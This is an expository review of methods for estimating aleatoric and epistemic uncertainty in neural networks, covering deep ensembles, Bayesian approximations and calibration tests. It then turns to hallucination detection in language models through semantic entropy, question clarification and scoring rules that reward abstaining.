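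The comparison included a bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network at prediction time. It also included three ways to approximate a Bayesian distribution over weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the distribution with a sequence of random samples.

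| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 points and less than a third with 500. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, although its members are trained on different data. Its resamples all come from one dataset and can't contain anything the dataset lacks.

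For a test on real data, the researchers used 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips to predict how long a trip would take. They divided the records into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The average variance across these 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave a variance of 0.0083, which is close to the procedural part but about a third below the total.

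In the taxi results, the noise in trip times was about 0.122, nearly ten times the whole reference variance, so leaving out data uncertainty hardly changed the total uncertainty. The ensemble's estimate of the noise was almost exactly right on average, and bias distorted it mainly where the predictions were worst. The omission matters most to a developer who uses the epistemic estimate alone, for instance to decide whether to collect more data.

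### The advice for safety-critical use

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic estimates are fit for high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand their limitations and developers acknowledge them. For safety-critical applications, they recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating these estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. They also recommend combining several methods, since different methods capture different components of the uncertainty.

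Jiménez and colleagues' results contradict their advice about lower bounds. They state that every method's estimates fall below the reference, but with 100 training points, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 52 times the reference variance and the Laplace approximation 103 times. The reference leaves out bias, which is also reducible, but these two methods' average bias was under 0.2, far too small to explain the difference. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the underlying function. On the taxi data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimate was again too high, by a factor of nine.

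Deep ensembles underestimated epistemic uncertainty on average, but not for every input. The ensemble's estimate was below the reference for about 80% of taxi trips according to the paper's text, or 70% according to a caption. It was above the reference for the remaining trips, though bias may account for some of these. A developer can therefore expect a deep ensemble to underestimate epistemic uncertainty overall, but cannot treat its estimate for a single patient or road scene as a minimum.

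Comparing a model's predicted variance with its actual error can fail to reveal bias. The network that misses the true mean by 0.5 predicts a variance of 0.26, and its average squared error on new data will also be 0.26. The two match because the total uncertainty is correct and only its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is wrong. Better signs of bias would be errors in the same direction on similar inputs, or a different model that predicts the same outcomes more accurately. Because the total is correct, this kind of bias does less harm to abstention, which works best with total uncertainty, than to decisions about what data to collect.

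Combining methods can show that something is wrong but not which estimate to believe. On the taxi data, the epistemic estimates ranged from 0.0055 for variational inference to 0.1148 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The first was too low and the second too high, but this could be seen only by comparing them with the reference distribution, which took a hundred times as much data to compute as training a single network.

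### Whether rankings are enough

To spot unfamiliar inputs, a model only needs to give them higher epistemic estimates than familiar ones, even if the overall level of the estimates is arbitrary. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential methods have often done well at the task, although these methods did badly at it in the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Bias can also make the ranking wrong. In the artificial data, Jiménez and colleagues found that bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate and largely uncorrelated with it, so the worst predictions need not receive the highest epistemic estimates.

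Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, blame the two-way distinction itself. Researchers use its two terms for at least four things: how much the data vary, how well a model predicts, how uncertain its predictions are, and how far that uncertainty would fall with more data. They propose defining uncertainty in terms of a decision and its loss. A model's uncertainty is then the loss it should expect from the action that is best according to its own predictions. The reducible part is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, if the model learned from unlimited further data collected in a specified way.

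By this definition, the epistemic term in the entropy formula is only an estimate of the reducible part. It relies on the model's own predictions of future data, which can be very inaccurate when the model has seen little data. Yet in the paper's active-learning experiments, choosing examples by this term worked better than choosing them by total uncertainty, even though total uncertainty was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the term is a better guide to how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters, and active learning depends on such short-run gains. In the 2026 benchmark, total uncertainty worked better on tabular data, so the epistemic term's advantage is not general.

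The two groups agree that the standard estimates can be badly wrong, but they disagree about how to classify bias. Jiménez and colleagues count it as a part of epistemic uncertainty that these estimates miss, and want separate names for each component. Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty from its accuracy, and hold that only a comparison with outside data can establish accuracy.

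### Testing the estimates against outcomes

A model's probabilities are calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Developers can check this using outcomes alone, so extending the idea to epistemic uncertainty is attractive. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) treats an ensemble as the set of its members' predictions and all their weighted averages. The set passes the test if at least one weighted average is calibrated. If two members predict 60% and 80% for a group of inputs, for example, the set passes if the event happens 70% of the time and fails if it happens 90% of the time. A very wide set passes easily, so the test can show that an ensemble has too little epistemic uncertainty but not that it has too much. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues presented another test for such sets in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic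 uncertainty representations* (2025).

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a condition on the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Among inputs that receive the same predictions from the ensemble's members, the variance of those predictions should equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency of the event. If two members predict 60% and 80%, the variance is 0.01. If the event happens in 70% of these cases, each prediction is off by 0.1, so the average squared distance is also 0.01 and the ensemble meets the condition. If it happens in 90%, the predictions are off by 0.3 and 0.1, so the average squared distance is 0.05 and the reported uncertainty is too low by 0.04.

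In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, two methods that randomly disable parts of a network did fairly well, and random forests did worst of the methods that suit the test. Bayesian logistic regression, a linear model, was almost perfect on artificial data that matched its assumptions but second worst on the photographs. Hoarau describes the approach as complementary to the position paper. On this view, bias prevents anyone from fully estimating epistemic uncertainty, but users can still trust a model locally if it meets the condition.

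Meeting this condition is weak evidence that the spread is the right size, though. The average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency. The condition therefore holds whenever the average prediction matches the group's observed frequency, however much the members disagree. If both members had predicted 70%, they would have met the condition with an epistemic uncertainty of zero. Grouping can also hide bias. If the true chance is 50% for half the inputs in a group and 90% for the other half, predicting 70% for all of them meets the condition, although every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points.

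## Detecting hallucinations in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman first posted their survey in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and wrote about predicting labels and numbers. Other researchers extended the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to hallucinations. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021), an early example, used deep ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty about each generated word and test whether both were related to hallucination in the same way. Hüllermeier has since co-written *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2026) with Walha, Gruber and colleagues, but without Waegeman.

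### Comparing several answers

Training several large language models to compare them is too expensive, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the randomness within one model in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word-piece and draws one, so the same question can produce different answers. They wanted to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next.

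The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.
4. Flag the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

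The result is called semantic entropy. Without the grouping step, ten phrasings of one correct answer would look like uncertainty. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting works about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, which means that a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one 79% of the time. The average was 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They also divided GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly.

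The grouping step can fail. When some answers dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998, the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation the method needs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single pass, though less accurately than methods that use ten times as much computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) gets the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average and highest entropy of the word-pieces in a single answer. Across eight benchmarks and ten models, their score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that use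 many answers.

### Harmless variety and consistent errors

Being cheaper doesn't change what these scores measure. Consider ten answers to each of these questions.

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a capital on the Danube | 5 Vienna, 5 Budapest | 1 | 10 |
| An obscure person's birth year | the same wrong year 10 times | 0 | 0 |
| The same birth year, from another model | 10 different years | 3.32 | at most 1 |

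The method works well on the last row, because the model is guessing and its guesses vary. But it flags the Danube question, where every answer is right, and misses the repeated wrong year. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to flag the repeated year would also flag the Danube question.

The variety in the Danube answers is aleatoric, because the question has several right answers and more training would not reduce them to one. Ten answers from one model reflect only one set of probabilities, so their entropy estimates total uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues state that they don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that doing so would improve the approach.

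The repeated wrong year resembles the bias that is mistaken for certainty in an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), a position paper, argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are and so cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues had already excluded such errors from what their method aimed to detect. They still argued that confabulations were a main category of error, because their method did better than a trained classifier that could in theory detect other kinds too. That result came from models that are now several generations old.

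### Separating variety from ignorance

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues tried to isolate epistemic uncertainty by adding an earlier answer to the prompt and checking whether the model follows it. If the prompt for the Danube question adds that Budapest is one answer, a model that has learned the facts well should still give Vienna about as often as before. But if a model has learned almost nothing about a person, a birth year in the prompt may be the best evidence it has, and its next answers will move towards that year. A large shift therefore suggests ignorance, although a model that always gives the same wrong year might not shift at all.

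Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested this method and several others on questions with more than one right answer. They define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true distribution of answers:

epistemic uncertainty = Σ p\*(y) log₂ [p\*(y)/p(y)],

where p\* is the true distribution and p is the model's. If only one answer is right, this equals −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot give much of it to the right answer. Low entropy is a less certain sign. A confident model can be wrong, but a model that is accurate on average can't be confidently wrong very often.

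The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. If a model gives Vienna and Budapest a probability of 0.5 each, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when both are equally good answers and one bit when only Vienna is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

To get true distributions, Tomov and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia states each fact. For a question about the essential components of the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The table gives the range of scores across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher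 estimate has the higher true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Feeding back an answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

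The method designed for questions with several answers did no better than the other methods. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores even tended to rank hallucinated and correct answers in the wrong order.

The Wikipedia standard is strange for detecting hallucinations, because a model that always answers "heat" is right every time but counts as highly uncertain, since its probabilities are far from 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing right answers with wrong ones, and finds the same kind of failure. When a question had several right answers, correct answers had higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Questions that left out a necessary detail had the opposite problem. Models often settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than those for wrong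 answers.

When a question is unclear, a system can try filling in the missing detail. Walha and colleagues, who build on a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues, have GPT-4o write up to ten clarified versions of a question and then have the model under test answer each version ten times. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about a team or a player. If the model always answers the New York Yankees for the team and Yogi Berra for the player, all the uncertainty comes from the question. Disagreement between versions is therefore aleatoric and the variation that remains within each version is epistemic, which is the reverse of the entropy split for ensembles. Walha and colleagues also replace the groups with degrees of similarity, so that "extremely high" and "somewhat high" count as partly alike.

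On 200 AmbigQA questions, their aleatoric estimate distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.69 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 0.60 for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. Semantic entropy was near chance, at 0.53 and 0.46. Their total uncertainty also predicted errors on TriviaQA better than semantic entropy did, at 0.92 and 0.85 against 0.85 and 0.72. All five methods compared predicted errors less well for the larger model, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are more consistent.

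Walha and colleagues evaluated the aleatoric and total estimates but not the epistemic one, which matters most for hallucinations. Their method also wouldn't solve the Danube case. That question is already clear, so the model would probably still give both capitals after clarification, and the method would count this variation as epistemic uncertainty.

### Uncertainty in a conversation

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits chatbots poorly, however well it is estimated. They first point out that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose only two models of a coin toss remain plausible, one certain of heads and the other certain of tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure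 how much the models disagree, but close to zero for those who count how many models remain.

Kirchhof and colleagues mainly argue that, in a conversation, whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on when somebody decides to stop asking questions. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the chatbot must answer from those words alone. It becomes epistemic if the chatbot can ask which country the user means, and aleatoric again if the user doesn't know. Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to work on detecting missing information, choosing good follow-up questions, and explaining in words which answers are possible and what information would decide between them.

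The best reply is that the 2021 survey already allowed new measurements to move the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and a follow-up question is such a measurement. Once a developer specifies what the chatbot can do next, such as ask the user or search the web, the distinction again separates uncertainty those actions could reduce from uncertainty they could not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) favours a broader definition of this sort. There is also evidence that separating the sources of uncertainty helps. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), information about whether a question was ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested.

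The reply leaves a practical problem unsolved, because a chatbot often can't determine in advance whether the user has the missing information. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when the output goes to another program.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

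A good uncertainty estimate is of little use if a model learns in training to answer even when it is uncertain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucinations to two stages of training.

A language model is first trained to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate this to the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or false, which any language model can do if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can recognise a correct one that was missing from its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong,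 even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

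Their remedy resembles the reject option, except that the test states the rule in its instructions: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right should therefore answer when t is 0.5, for an expected 0.2 points, and decline when t is 0.75, where answering would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test would carry little weight against so many others that reward guessing.

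This is an argument about incentives, and it includes no training experiment to show how much hallucinations would fall. It also depends on p being accurate. A model that gives a wrong birth year a probability of 99% would still answer at t = 0.9, although repeated penalties during training might reduce that confidence.

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) shows that models seldom signal doubt unprompted, with no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedging was so rare that it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models also gave 471 answers to questions that left out essential information. Of these, 52% were wrong, and only 27 first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information.
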